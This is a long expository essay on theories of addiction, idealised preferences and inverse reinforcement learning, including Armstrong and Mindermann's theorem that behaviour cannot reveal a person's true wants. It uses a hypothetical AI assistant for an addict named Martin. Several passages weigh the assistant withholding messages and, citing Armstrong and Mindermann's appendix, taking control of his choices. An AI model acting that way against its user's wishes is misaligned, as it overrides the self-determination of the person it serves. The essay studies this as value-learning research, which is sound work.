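Bernheim and Rangel drew on work by the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, who proposed their own theory in 1993 and reviewed the evidence for it in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024). According to the theory, dopamine produces "wanting", a pull towards a reward that cues can trigger, but not liking, the pleasure of getting it. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more reactive to drug cues for months or years. "Wanting" then grows while liking stays the same or declines.

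*The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* distinguishes wanting in the ordinary sense, which is a thought with a definite goal, from "wanting" in quotation marks, which depends much more on cues than on goals. Martin could want, in the ordinary sense, to go home while "wanting" heroin intensely.

The first evidence came from rats, which lick their lips when they enjoy a sweet taste. After researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions, the rats never ate or pursued any reward of their own accord. They still licked their lips as usual when sugar solution reached their mouths, although Berridge had expected animals without dopamine to stop enjoying sweet tastes. Later studies in humans found that suppressing dopamine reduced people's reported wanting for rewards, including drugs, but not their liking. A medicine that acted only on craving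 might therefore leave the pleasure of the high unchanged.

One experiment let cocaine users press either of two buttons, one for saline and the other for a dose of cocaine too low to feel. The users said that both buttons gave them nothing and that they had been sampling the two equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more often. Anyone inferring their wants from their presses would have found a preference for cocaine that the users did not know they had. Pressing a button for a tiny dose in a laboratory is very different from buying heroin from a friend, but the experiment does show that people can work for a drug without consciously wanting or enjoying it.

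Berridge and Aldridge put this in economists' terms. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has when a person chooses, and experienced utility is how good the outcome feels. A cue can raise decision utility without raising experienced utility.

An older theory says that addicts mainly take drugs to escape withdrawal and other distress. If so, Martin wants relief, and a sufficient dose of methadone should satisfy him. Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs for this reason. But people also relapse months after withdrawal has ended, and some become addicted to drugs such as cocaine that cause only weak withdrawal. If Robinson and Berridge are right, methadone could leave Martin comfortable all week and still vulnerable when he meets his friend.

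The models would lead Martin's AI assistant to treat the same Friday message differently:

| Model | What Friday's purchase was | What to do with the friend's message |
|---|---|---|
| Rational addiction | His best option, given his past use | Deliver it |
| Present bias | A choice that his long-run preferences rule out | Hold it if he would have agreed to that on Monday |
| Temptation | The easier of two costly options once heroin was in reach | Keep it away from him, even if he would probably resist |
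| Cue-triggered mistakes | Either a choice or a malfunction | Hold it until the effect of the cue has passed, then let him decide |
| Incentive sensitisation | A response to a surge of "wanting", perhaps with little liking | Recognise it as a cue, particularly when he is under stress |

Robinson and Berridge's theory gives the assistant the least guidance, because it explains what moves people but doesn't cover what is good for them. The assistant can't simply use liking as the standard instead, since Martin may enjoy heroin a great deal and still want to be rid of it.

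### Is it a choice or a compulsion?

These models bear on a long dispute about whether addicts can stop. In 2015 Nora Volkow, then director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, wrote that drugs deprive the brain of the capacity for free will. The psychologist Gene Heyman argues that addicts can still refuse drugs, and that ordinary principles of choice predict excessive drug use. His main evidence is that most addicts quit by about age 30, usually without professional help.

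The figures come from surveys of the general population, which include people who never go to a clinic. Three large American surveys found about 2,700 people who had at some time been dependent on an illegal drug. Their average age was about 42, and most had gone at least a year without meeting the criteria for dependence. About half of those who had been dependent on cocaine were no longer dependent within four years, though a quarter remained heavy users for ten years or more. Clinic patients do worse because they more often have other psychiatric and medical problems. The surveys could have missed some of the most severely addicted people, but they would have had to miss around 20 million to reverse the result.

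Addicts also respond to being paid to quit, whereas paying people with Alzheimer's disease to recover could not cure them. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, cite a workplace programme that paid American smokers $250 for passing a test at six months and $400 at twelve, which raised lasting quit rates by 5.8 percentage points. Treatment programmes that reward patients for staying off drugs have also reduced drug use.

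Even craving seems to depend on whether the drug is available. In a study from the 1970s, six heroin users lived on a locked ward at McLean Hospital in Massachusetts, where they could have heroin only on some days. They craved it most when they knew it was available and least when it wasn't. People may learn not to crave what they can't get, because such craving is unpleasant, or knowing that heroin is available may itself be a powerful cue for craving. A study of six people on one ward is too small to decide between these explanations, but both suggest that keeping heroin out of Martin's reach might weaken his craving as well as frustrate it.

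Defenders of the compulsion view can accept nearly all of this. Robinson and Berridge themselves write that only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and that many who abuse drugs in their twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties. They want to explain the others, who feel intense urges despite terrible consequences and often despite sincerely wanting to quit. Their theory could become circular, since one could reconcile it with any remission figure by saying that whoever quit had never been sensitised. To avoid this, researchers would need to measure sensitisation first and then see who quits.

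The evidence for choice rules out a strong version of compulsion, in which only outside treatment can stop an addict. It doesn't rule out Bernheim and Rangel's version, in which people respond to prices, avoid cues and enter treatment, but still sometimes take the drug when they would prefer not to. Someone who quits at 30 may have spent the previous eight years failing to resist, and someone who never quits may have wanted the drug all along.

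If drug use is a choice, as Heyman argues, better alternatives should reduce it. This doesn't imply that addicts deserve punishment, though his view is sometimes mistaken for that claim. The philosopher Hanna Pickard, who also holds that addicts retain control over their drug use, recommends that clinicians treat patients as responsible for what they do without blaming them. A helper who accepts Heyman's account would look first for jobs, families and other rewards that could compete with heroin, while one who accepts Robinson and Berridge's compulsion theory would look first for the cues and moments of stress that trigger the urge.

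### People who pay to bind themselves

Demand for commitment is more direct evidence against rational addiction. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, define a preference for commitment as strictly preferring a smaller set of options to a larger set that contains it. No one in Becker and Murphy's model would pay to have options removed.

Giné and colleagues tested a special savings account with smokers on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Staff from a local bank approached people who were smoking in the street and offered the account to a randomly chosen group. Customers deposited at least 50 pesos, about a dollar, to open it. They could add more each week, and most could have a collector pick up their deposits, but they could not withdraw anything. After six months they took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned their money without interest if they passed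 and gave it to charity if they failed.

Eleven percent of the smokers signed up. They put in 550 pesos on average, roughly a fifth of a month's income and about what they would have spent on cigarettes in six months. At twelve months, when no money was at stake, the bank ran a surprise test. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group. Between 8.9% and 14.7% of the control group had quit, depending on how one counts the people the bank couldn't test. The comparison includes everyone who turned the offer down, so the effect on those who signed was presumably much larger. Another group was offered cards with unpleasant pictures of what smoking does to the body. Nearly everyone accepted the cards, but they had no detectable effect.

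But 66% of those who signed failed to quit and lost their deposits. They may have overestimated their self-control, or known the odds and thought trying was worth the money. Those who failed had made fewer and smaller deposits.

J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a summary from a research centre for anti-poverty trials, notes that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the money at stake and how much from the collectors' weekly visits. A perfectly consistent planner might pay for encouragement, but it is hard to see why he would also want to risk his savings. The trial is therefore good evidence that some smokers expect to act against their present plans, but it doesn't show which of the other models describes them. One way to find out would be to offer binding contracts to former smokers who are already sure to abstain. The temptation model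 predicts that some of them would still pay to put cigarettes out of reach, while the present-bias model predicts that none would.

Signing the contract shows that, on that day, these smokers wanted their later selves not to smoke and would risk money on it. It doesn't establish that they were unwilling addicts in Frankfurt's sense, people who disown their desire to smoke. A smoker who regards cigarettes as a real pleasure he can no longer afford has as much reason to sign as one who regards his craving as alien to him. Giné and colleagues mention an experiment in which 37 of 51 business students chose binding deadlines for their coursework, and few of those students can have disowned their desire for free time.

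We can infer even less from a refusal to sign. The 89% who declined may have been content to smoke, confident that they could quit unaided, certain that they would fail, or unwilling to hand money to a stranger in the street. An observer who counted only commitments would group the smokers who were certain they would fail with the willing addicts.

Bernheim and Rangel report that some experienced drug users enter detox to lower their tolerance and make the next high stronger, with no intention of staying sober.

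## True preferences, biases and idealised choice

When a man checks into detox, he may be trying to give up heroin or to make his next dose feel stronger. Economists and philosophers have often dealt with such cases by looking behind the choice for a true or "idealised" preference, meaning what he would prefer under better conditions, such as knowing the facts and thinking clearly. If Martin has such a preference, his AI assistant could follow it instead of deciding whether to believe him on Monday or on Friday.

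### Definitions of a true preference

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist Harsanyi called the preferences that show in a person's behaviour "manifest preferences", including any that rest on false beliefs, careless logic or a passing strong emotion. A person's true preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the best state of mind for choosing rationally. Harsanyi also held a principle he called preference autonomy, that the ultimate test of what is good for someone can only be that person's own wants. If someone wants something that is bad for them, that want must conflict with what they prefer at some deeper level.

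Harsanyi later used drug addiction as a test case in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. An addict has strong reasons to quit, but he enjoys the euphoria and dreads withdrawal. If he decides after careful reflection that he should quit, and shows he means it by seeking medical help, Harsanyi concludes that quitting is his real preference, no matter how rarely he resists the urge. If he reflects just as carefully and decides to keep the habit, Harsanyi accepts that as his real preference too. By this definition, Martin prefers to abstain and Frankfurt's willing addict prefers heroin.

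The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test that a therapist could, in principle, carry out. It counts a desire as rational if the desire would survive, or arise from, "cognitive psychotherapy" (quoted in Murphy 1999), which means confronting the desire with all the relevant information available (Velleman 1988). Suppose a therapist vividly and repeatedly describes overdoses and ruined families to Martin, who already knows most of this. A craving that starts when he sees a friend doesn't rest on any belief about heroin, so it may well survive the treatment. If it does, Brandt's test would classify Martin's desire for heroin as rational, alongside his desire to be rid of it. The test is good at removing desires that depend on ignorance, but it may not remove a desire that someone fully understands and hates.

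Goodin (1995) argued in *Laundering preferences* that a government that adds up people's preferences should leave some out on the basis of those people's other preferences. Sometimes the other preference is an explicit preference about preferences. When weakness of will leads someone to act on a desire he wishes he didn't have, policymakers should instead count the preference he wishes he had. They would therefore count Martin's preference for abstinence rather than his preference for heroin. The other preference can also be implicit. A driver who refuses to wear a seat belt probably has plans that depend on staying healthy, so policymakers may disregard the refusal. The same argument could exclude the willing addict's preference for heroin, although he is content with it, because most of his other plans presumably require him to stay alive.

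Goodin also distinguished between input filters, which keep a preference out of the calculation, and output filters, which let it in but forbid certain results. A rule that Martin's assistant must never buy heroin is an output filter. The craving would still influence everything else the assistant did for him, so the assistant might arrange for him to run into the friend. An input filter would prevent this by leaving the craving out of the calculation.

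In a footnote, Goodin admitted that if preferences differ only in strength, there is no reason to favour a weak higher-order preference over a strong first-order one. To justify leaving out the first-order preference, one has to appeal to something like people's self-respect, or to Watson's distinction between valuing and desiring. Laundering preferences, or leaving some of them out, therefore depends on a prior view of which wants are a person's own.

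The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein offered a shorter test in their book *Nudge* (2008). A nudge changes how options appear to people without removing any, and it should make them better off "as judged by themselves". But Martin will judge the assistant's decision to hold back the friend's message differently on Friday evening than on Saturday morning. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) that Thaler and Sunstein in effect rely on what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The last condition assumes an answer to the question about Martin. Self-control means acting on the right desire despite the others, and even a willing addict who is short of money needs it to save up for heroin. An observer must therefore already know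 which desire is right to say what someone with complete self-control would choose.

### Three definitions of bias

To find a true preference, an observer has to remove the effects of bias from what a person does. At least three definitions of bias are in use:

- a departure from the axioms of rational choice, such as the requirement that a preference between two options should not depend on what else is available;
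- a departure from what the person would choose if informed and calm, which is roughly Harsanyi's view;
- an influence on a choice that the person disowns.

Under the last definition, from the blog post *Learning (meta-)preferences*, something counts as a bias only if the person regards it as one at some level. The post also bases a formula for value learning on this definition.

The post illustrates the difference with two desserts. The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser supposedly ordered apple pie when the choice was apple or blueberry. When the waitress came back to say there was also cherry, he said that in that case he would have the blueberry. The joke is that the cherry pie gives him no reason to switch between the other two. In the second example, a polite guest always leaves the largest slice of cake for somebody else. Offered a small slice and a medium one, she takes the small one.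 If the host adds a large slice, she takes the medium one. Her choices follow the same pattern as Morgenbesser's and break the same axiom, but she hasn't made a mistake.

A defender of the axioms can call the guest consistent by describing her choice as one between "the largest slice" and "a slice that leaves a larger one for someone else". But Morgenbesser is consistent too if blueberry pie when cherry is available counts as a different dish from blueberry pie when it isn't. Someone has to decide which descriptions are reasonable, and the axioms don't help with that. The definition based on disowning handles these cases better, because many people would disown Morgenbesser's switch but few would disown good manners.

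It does worse in other cases, such as those of Killmister's Sally, who has embraced her unreasonable fear of flying, and Huckleberry Finn, who disowns his sympathy for Jim.

| Case | Does it break an axiom? | Does it differ from informed, calm choice? | Does the person disown the influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guest takes the second-largest slice | Yes | No | No |
| A smoker thinks smoking is harmless | No | Yes, if he would stop on learning the truth | No |
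| Sally plans her holidays around her fear | No | Probably | No |
| An addict hates his craving but gives in every night | No | Yes, if he would abstain when calm | Yes |
| Huck lies to protect Jim | No | It depends on what a calm, informed Huck would think of slavery | Yes |

Addiction alone doesn't break the axioms, since a man who takes heroin every night regardless of the alternatives is choosing consistently. Martin does break a requirement of consistency over time, because on Monday he plans to abstain on Friday, and on Friday he buys. But he could meet that requirement just as well by not making the plan as by keeping it.

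An observer who relied only on what people disown would miss the smoker's error and treat Huck's kindness as a bias. The observer could instead ask what people would disown if they were informed and calm. That would identify the smoker's error and perhaps avoid treating Huck's kindness as a bias, but it makes the definition depend on idealised conditions as well.

### Wants that rest on false beliefs

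The smoker in the table needs different treatment from Martin. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, explains why with an account of how some wants derive from others. People often value one thing because they believe it will affect something else they care about. The value of an outcome is its value in itself plus the difference the person expects it to make to other outcomes. For a smoker worried about a single illness, this becomes

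value of smoking = pleasure of smoking + (expected change in the chance of illness × value of being ill)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a smoker values the pleasure of smoking at 5 and the illness at −100. If he believes smoking raises his chance of illness by one percentage point, smoking is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to him, so he smokes. If it actually raises the chance by 20 points, the correct figure is 5 − 20 = −15. His preferences are the same in both calculations, and only his belief about the risk is wrong.

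De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help such a person smoke. Harsanyi would say no. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly thinks it will cure him, when only medicine A will. Ron's goal is to recover, so even by his own standard he should get A.

In most cases it is easier for the assistant to tell the smoker the truth and see what he does. He may stop wanting to smoke. He may decide that the pleasure is worth the risk, in which case the want no longer rests on a mistake. Or he may still crave cigarettes but wish he didn't, in which case a mistaken want has become a disowned one. The truth about heroin is less likely to change what Martin wants, because he already knows most of it and craves the drug anyway.

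The smoker also has no preference about how he is modelled that would help the assistant. He sees nothing wrong with wanting cigarettes and would presumably object if a machine treated the want as a malfunction. A value learner that corrected only the wants people disown would keep buying his cigarettes. One that silently substituted the correct belief for his would stop buying them without giving him a chance to argue, and he might have reasons the assistant doesn't know about.

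### The inner rational agent

All this assumes that a true preference exists, which Infante and colleagues doubt. They describe an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug would sell it for a median price of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being told that one owns a mug is hardly a good reason to value it twice as highly, but it is unclear which of the two figures is the mistake.

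Behavioural economists usually treat such inconsistencies as errors and try to work out what people would have chosen without them. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. They argue that this approach models a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped in a faulty psychological shell. They also argue that nobody has given a psychological account of how this inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

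"Preference purification and the inner rational agent" introduces SuperReasoner, a character who is just like an ordinary man, Joe, except that he has unlimited intelligence, information and self-control. In a cafeteria, Joe takes whichever of the cream cake and the fruit is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine which is better overall. If they don't, he makes no error of reasoning by following Joe's inclination and taking what is in front. If rationality required a fixed preference between cake and fruit, SuperReasoner would have to invent one, and the cafeteria manager would learn nothing about Joe from it.

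Infante and colleagues argue against identifying the inner agent with slow, deliberate thinking and the shell with fast, automatic thinking. They say that deliberate thinking evolved later and seems mostly to support the automatic kind, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a complete and consistent set of preferences by itself.

They do accept that some choices are plain mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing. They also say that a two-system model is perhaps reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit, and for former users who avoid cues. Martin comes close to fitting this description, so their critique is much stronger for cake and fruit than for heroin. Joe may have no view about which he should eat, whereas Martin has a settled view about heroin, at least on Mondays, and has made sacrifices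 to act on it. An assistant that follows this view relies on something he actually thinks, so it doesn't need to imagine a perfect reasoner inside him.

Hausman defended purification in a similar way. He described someone who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it and regrets each one. He argued that these facts are enough to conclude that she would prefer fruit if she were rational, whatever goes on in her brain. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) replied in *'On the Econ within'*, acknowledging that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they were criticising.

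A more precise version of Hausman's defence defines a person's purified preferences as those of an imaginary counterpart whose attitudes all fit together and who otherwise differs from the person as little as possible. This avoids positing the inner agent, but there may be several such counterparts. Martin's attitudes would fit together if he either lost the intention to buy heroin on Fridays or gave up on quitting, and nobody has shown how to measure which change is smaller.

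Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest aim, which they call regularisation. A doctor might have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about treatments. She may need to make the answers consistent first, but she needn't claim that the patient held the consistent version all along. Martin's assistant is in much the same position. If its model of him partly reflects how its designers chose to tidy up his behaviour, he has good reason to want a say in how they do it.

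### Who chooses the conditions

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that idealised preferences already give him that say.

1. Idealised preferences are those a person would have under certain conditions, typically rational reflection, full information, no pressure and enough time.
2. A person may reject these conditions. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.
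3. The conditions are therefore themselves meta-preferences.
4. So nobody can define what is in a person's best interests without taking that person's meta-preferences into account.

To support step 2, they cite a study in which emotional decisions were more consistent than unemotional ones. Consistency is a poor guide here, since Martin's most reliable decisions are the ones he makes after meeting his friend. But step 2 doesn't need the study. Infante and colleagues point out that people who know their choices depend on context might still want others to respect those choices, and people who want this are also rejecting idealised conditions.

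Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2 alone. Patients have preferences about which medical tests they take, but that doesn't make a test's accuracy a matter of preference. Similarly, someone could hold that the choices a person makes when informed and calm are the better guide to what is good for them, whether or not they agree. That would be a claim about what is good for people, not anyone's meta-preference.

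Harsanyi can't easily insist that a person's true preferences are the ones he has when calm, because he promised to judge people only by their own wants. Thaler and Sunstein made much the same promise. If a man trusts himself most when he is angry or in love, an observer who insists on calm is applying somebody else's standard to him. The argument therefore works against anyone who accepts preference autonomy, and these are the people who most need idealised preferences. Others can reject it, but they must then admit that their account is partly paternalistic.

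It also works better for some conditions than for others. Ron's wish to recover gives him a reason to want the facts about his medicine, so the demand for information follows from his own aims, but nothing comparable supports the demand for calm. Even the demand for information has exceptions, since some people would rather not know whether they carry the gene for an incurable disease.

If Martin's meta-preferences help set the conditions, the assistant still has to decide when to ask him about them. Suppose he says on Monday that the assistant should trust what he decides when calm. If he says the same on Friday while craving, the conditions are settled as far as he is concerned. But if he says on Friday that he is only honest with himself when craving, each answer favours the state of mind he was in when he gave it. Asking which answer he prefers would repeat the problem one level up, as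 in Watson's regress of higher-order desires.

Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference should not override a strongly held first-order preference. This is sensible, but Martin's craving is his strongest preference on Friday evening, so the rule could favour it.

### Values in place of preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a broader objection, that values are what matters and preferences are at best a sign of them. They and Edelman also complain that revealed preferences hide people's reasons, and this complaint applies to idealised preferences too. However well informed a person is, the fact that they rank work above family doesn't show why they do.

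De Font-Reaulx makes a related point about utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome according to how much a person prefers it. They can represent that a woman values being vaccinated and not having flu, but not that she values being vaccinated because she values not having flu. Hausman goes further and denies that satisfying preferences amounts to well-being, even when the preferences are informed and rational. Infante and colleagues report that he thinks preferences are usually good evidence of what benefits people, because people usually choose with their own benefit in mind.

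Knowing Martin's reasons changes how the assistant can help him. If it knows only that he prefers abstaining to using heroin, it can hold back messages and suggest other buses. If it also knows that he wants to quit so that his sister can rely on him again, it can suggest that he spend Friday evening at her house.

But someone would still have to decide which of Martin's attachments are values. The addicts McConnell quotes on their love of using sound like they are describing something they value. Discounting what they said because they were addicted assumes that the drug distorted their judgement, and checking what they would say when informed and calm relies on idealised conditions again. Learning values would give the assistant richer information about Martin than a ranking does, but the assistant would still need a way to tell a value from a craving he has learned to defend.

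## Why behaviour alone cannot separate an addiction from a preference

Since 2000, engineers have been building systems for roughly the purpose of working out what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't settle what a person wants, however much of it a system observes. Martin's assistant therefore can't resolve its uncertainty about him just by collecting more data on his behaviour.

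### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a system a reward function and the system finds, by trial and error, the behaviour that earns the most reward. This works well for chess, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, but badly for cleaning a table, because nobody knows how to write down the reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, the system instead observes what someone does and infers the reward function that would explain it.

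Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists had been doing something very similar since the 1980s. The largest application they know of, in Google Maps, used 110 million trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

Any such inference needs an assumption about how wants lead to actions. A very common one is noisy rationality, which says that people usually pick the best option but make random mistakes:

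chance of choosing an option ∝ exp(value of the option / σ)

Here the value includes expected future consequences, and σ sets how noisy the choices are. Suppose Martin uses heroin on nine out of ten evenings when he meets his friend. The odds are 9 to 1, so under the model heroin is worth about 2.2σ more to him than going home (2.2 is the natural logarithm of 9). If he gave in 99 times out of 100, the difference would rise to 4.6σ. The more consistently someone gives in to a craving, the more value the model assigns to the drug. Occasional slips can be treated as noise, but a mistake he makes every time is treated as a strong preference.

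Researchers knew from the start that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes nobody's choices. If the person is perfectly rational, an observer can remove much of the rest by watching him in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann identified another ambiguity that arises when the person may be irrational, and watching him in more environments doesn't remove it.

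### The theorem and its proof

Their set-up has three parts. A reward function *R* gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner *p* is the process, including the person's biases, that turns a reward function into behaviour. The behaviour is a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. A planner and a reward function form a decomposition of π if *p*(*R*) = π.

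They then assume that the observer knows π completely, including what Martin would do in situations that never arise. This is far more than any real system knows. The observer would learn nothing by watching Martin longer, because it can already predict everything he does.

**Theorem 1.** For any policy π and any reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π.

**Proof.** Let *p* be the planner that ignores its reward function and always produces π. Then *p*(*R*) = π, whatever *R* is.

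The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, but it means that a complete record of Martin's behaviour cannot rule out any account of what he wants. He might want to take heroin, to live without it, or to keep bees, if his planner is bad enough at achieving what he wants. They compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

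The same problem arises with the kinds of planner that people attribute to each other every day, not just with a planner that seems contrived because it ignores its reward function.

### Three accounts of Martin

Suppose that Martin is only ever in one of two situations. He is either cued, because he has just met his friend, or calm. In both situations he can use heroin or seek treatment, and what he does is use when cued and enrol when calm. Here are three decompositions of that policy:

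- **A, changing wants.** Martin is rational, and meeting his friend changes what he wants.
- **B, hijacked by cues.** Martin always wants treatment. When he is calm he acts on this, but a cue makes him use heroin whatever he wants.
- **C, pushed into treatment.** Martin always wants heroin. When he is with his friend he acts on this, but on calm mornings pressure from his sister and his doctor makes him enrol whatever he wants.

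| | Reward when cued: heroin / treatment | Reward when calm: heroin / treatment | Planner when cued | Planner when calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 / −1 | −1 / +1 | Picks the higher reward | Picks the higher reward |
| B | −1 / +1 | −1 / +1 | Always picks heroin | Picks the higher reward |
| C | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | Picks the higher reward | Always picks treatment |

All three models produce the same behaviour, even though the rewards in B are the exact negative of those in C. When Martin is cued, he picks heroin in A and C because it has the higher reward, and in B because the cue leaves him no alternative. When he is calm, he picks treatment in A and B because it has the higher reward, and in C because he is under pressure.

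Now suppose the assistant can decide what happens in each situation, and that a week contains one cued evening and one calm morning. If it acts on A, it gets Martin heroin in the evening and treatment in the morning. If it acts on B, he gets treatment both times, and if it acts on C, heroin both times. This is how much reward he loses each week, compared with the best he could have had:

| | Assistant acts on A | Assistant acts on B | Assistant acts on C |
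|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B is true | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| C is true | 2 | 4 | 0 |

For example, if B is true and the assistant acts on C, Martin gets −1 twice when he could have had +1 twice. That loss of 4 is the largest possible in this example.

Acting on A means giving Martin what he would have chosen anyway. It never loses more than 2 under the three accounts in this table, but Theorem 1 allows any others. Martin might want treatment when cued and heroin when calm, with a planner that always picks the worse option. This account also fits his behaviour, and if it is true, acting on A loses 4. An assistant that tossed a coin each time would lose 2 on average in the worst case, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller average loss.

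This is an instance of a general bound. For any policy π that the assistant might follow,

max over *R* of loss(π, *R*) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and *R* of loss(π′, *R*)

Whatever the assistant does, some reward function consistent with all of Martin's behaviour makes the assistant's loss at least half of the worst loss that any policy could cause under that function. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved this in 2017 for systems that observe a corrupted reward. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought that extending the result to human preferences took little work, and that the paper's real contribution was its argument about simplicity.

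Giving each account a probability doesn't help much either. All three accounts predict Martin's behaviour with certainty, so observing it leaves their probabilities unchanged. On a cued evening only B favours treatment, so the assistant should steer him towards treatment only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely. If it starts at 40%, six years of bank statements won't change that.

An experiment can't conclusively separate B from C. Suppose Martin has a calm morning on which nobody will ever find out whether he went to the clinic. C, as stated, predicts that he will use heroin, and B predicts that he will go. If he goes, that is evidence against C as stated. But a defender of C can reply that Martin has absorbed the pressure and feels his sister's disapproval even when he is alone. The experiment has ruled out C's original planner, but the same reward function fits his behaviour when paired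 with a new one. Most people would eventually find this defence strained, which suggests that simplicity might help separate B from C where behaviour can't.

Even if an assistant correctly settles on B, the result is awkward, because Martin does better when it takes over his choices. If it leaves him to choose, he gets −1 on Friday and +1 on Monday, for a total of 0. If it takes over, he gets 2. Armstrong and Mindermann accept in an appendix that the robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person. Their formalism doesn't yet represent self-determination, so Martin's interest in running his own life isn't counted unless someone writes it into the reward function.

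### Why simple explanations do not help

When theories fit the same data, scientists routinely prefer the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. They argue that following this rule leads to the wrong decompositions.

Three absurd decompositions are almost as short as any decomposition can be:

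- Martin wants nothing (every reward is 0), and his planner always produces π.
- Martin wants to do exactly what he does. His reward function gives 1 to whatever π specifies and 0 to anything else, and his planner picks the highest immediate reward.
- Martin hates everything he does. His reward function gives −1 to whatever π specifies and 0 to anything else, and his planner picks the lowest reward.

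Any decomposition contains enough information to generate π, since one can simply run the planner on the reward function. No decomposition can therefore be much shorter than π itself, and these three add only a few symbols to it. In the small example above, account A is practically the one in which Martin wants to do exactly what he does. (A full theory of rational addiction, with prices and a stock of past use, has much more structure.)

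A decomposition that people would find reasonable must also specify how far each of a person's choices falls short of the best one, in every situation. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. A reasonable decomposition has to include the fact that this is a bias, how large it is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that such decompositions are probably much longer than the minimum length.

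They also show that reversing both the planner and the reward function of any decomposition leaves the behaviour unchanged. If we define the negative of a planner by −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*), then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π. The reversal takes very little extra code, so for every sensible account of what Martin wants, there is one almost as simple in which he wants the opposite and systematically fails to get it.

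The descriptions of B and C are even closer in length. If you swap "cued" with "calm" and "heroin" with "treatment" in the description of B, you get the description of C. A measure of length could separate them only if it counted one of these words as longer than another.

Occam's razor still can't separate an addiction from a preference when it counts a program's running time as well as its length, because a planner that always produces the policy π runs about as fast as π does.

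### Does this prove too much?

Physicists explain the history of the universe with a set of laws and some initial conditions, and such explanations can be "degenerate" too. The initial conditions could be empty and the law could list every event, or the initial conditions could contain every event and the law could do nothing. Both explanations add little to a bare list of events, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

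This comparison exposes a gap in the argument. Perhaps the shortest program that produces Martin's behaviour works by calculating what he wants and then how cues distort it. The absurd decompositions all contain π, so they would then have to contain this program too, and would be slightly longer than the reasonable one. The complexity of the reasonable account doesn't close the gap, because Martin's behaviour is also very complicated.

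Defenders of the theorem can answer that physicists use Occam's razor to make predictions, and that it works just as well for predicting Martin's behaviour. Splitting his policy into wants and errors is a further step that changes no prediction. They can add that a reasonable decomposition yields a full list of Martin's biases as well as his behaviour, so it must be at least as long as the shortest program that produces both. Including the biases would add little length if a simple rule derived them from the behaviour, but nobody has found such a rule.

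The objection does show that the reasonable account might be the shortest, since the claim that it is longer remains a conjecture. The objection is weaker against mirror images. Under the standard conversion of length into probability, each extra bit halves an account's probability, so a reversal that takes ten bits makes an account about a thousand times less likely. But the programming language determines whether the account or its mirror image needs the extra bits. Neither B nor C contains a reversal that could count against it.

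### Normative assumptions

The observer lacks a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what counts as a want or an error. Observation alone cannot supply one, and Martin's log contains no reason to prefer one over another. A very short assumption would be enough in his case. "People want what they choose" selects A. "What someone does just after a drug cue is weak evidence of what he wants" selects B, and the same assumption about what someone does under family pressure selects C. The definitions of bias proposed by economists and philosophers can all serve as normative assumptions, and one could also choose an assumption by asking which one Martin himself would want.

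Many systems that seem to learn wants and biases from behaviour have such an assumption built in. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman designed one in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They had in mind cases like someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict that person's smoking well and still be wrong about what they value.

Their program describes a person by five unknowns: what he values, what he believes about the world, how steeply he discounts the future, how noisy his choices are, and whether he foresees his own inconsistency. It divides the value of a reward *d* days away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* is how steeply he discounts. This makes preferences reverse as a reward gets closer, much as present bias does. A "sophisticated" person expects the reversal and a "naive" one doesn't. The program first treats every combination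 of the five unknowns within set limits as equally likely, then uses Bayes' rule to work out which combinations best explain the observed actions.

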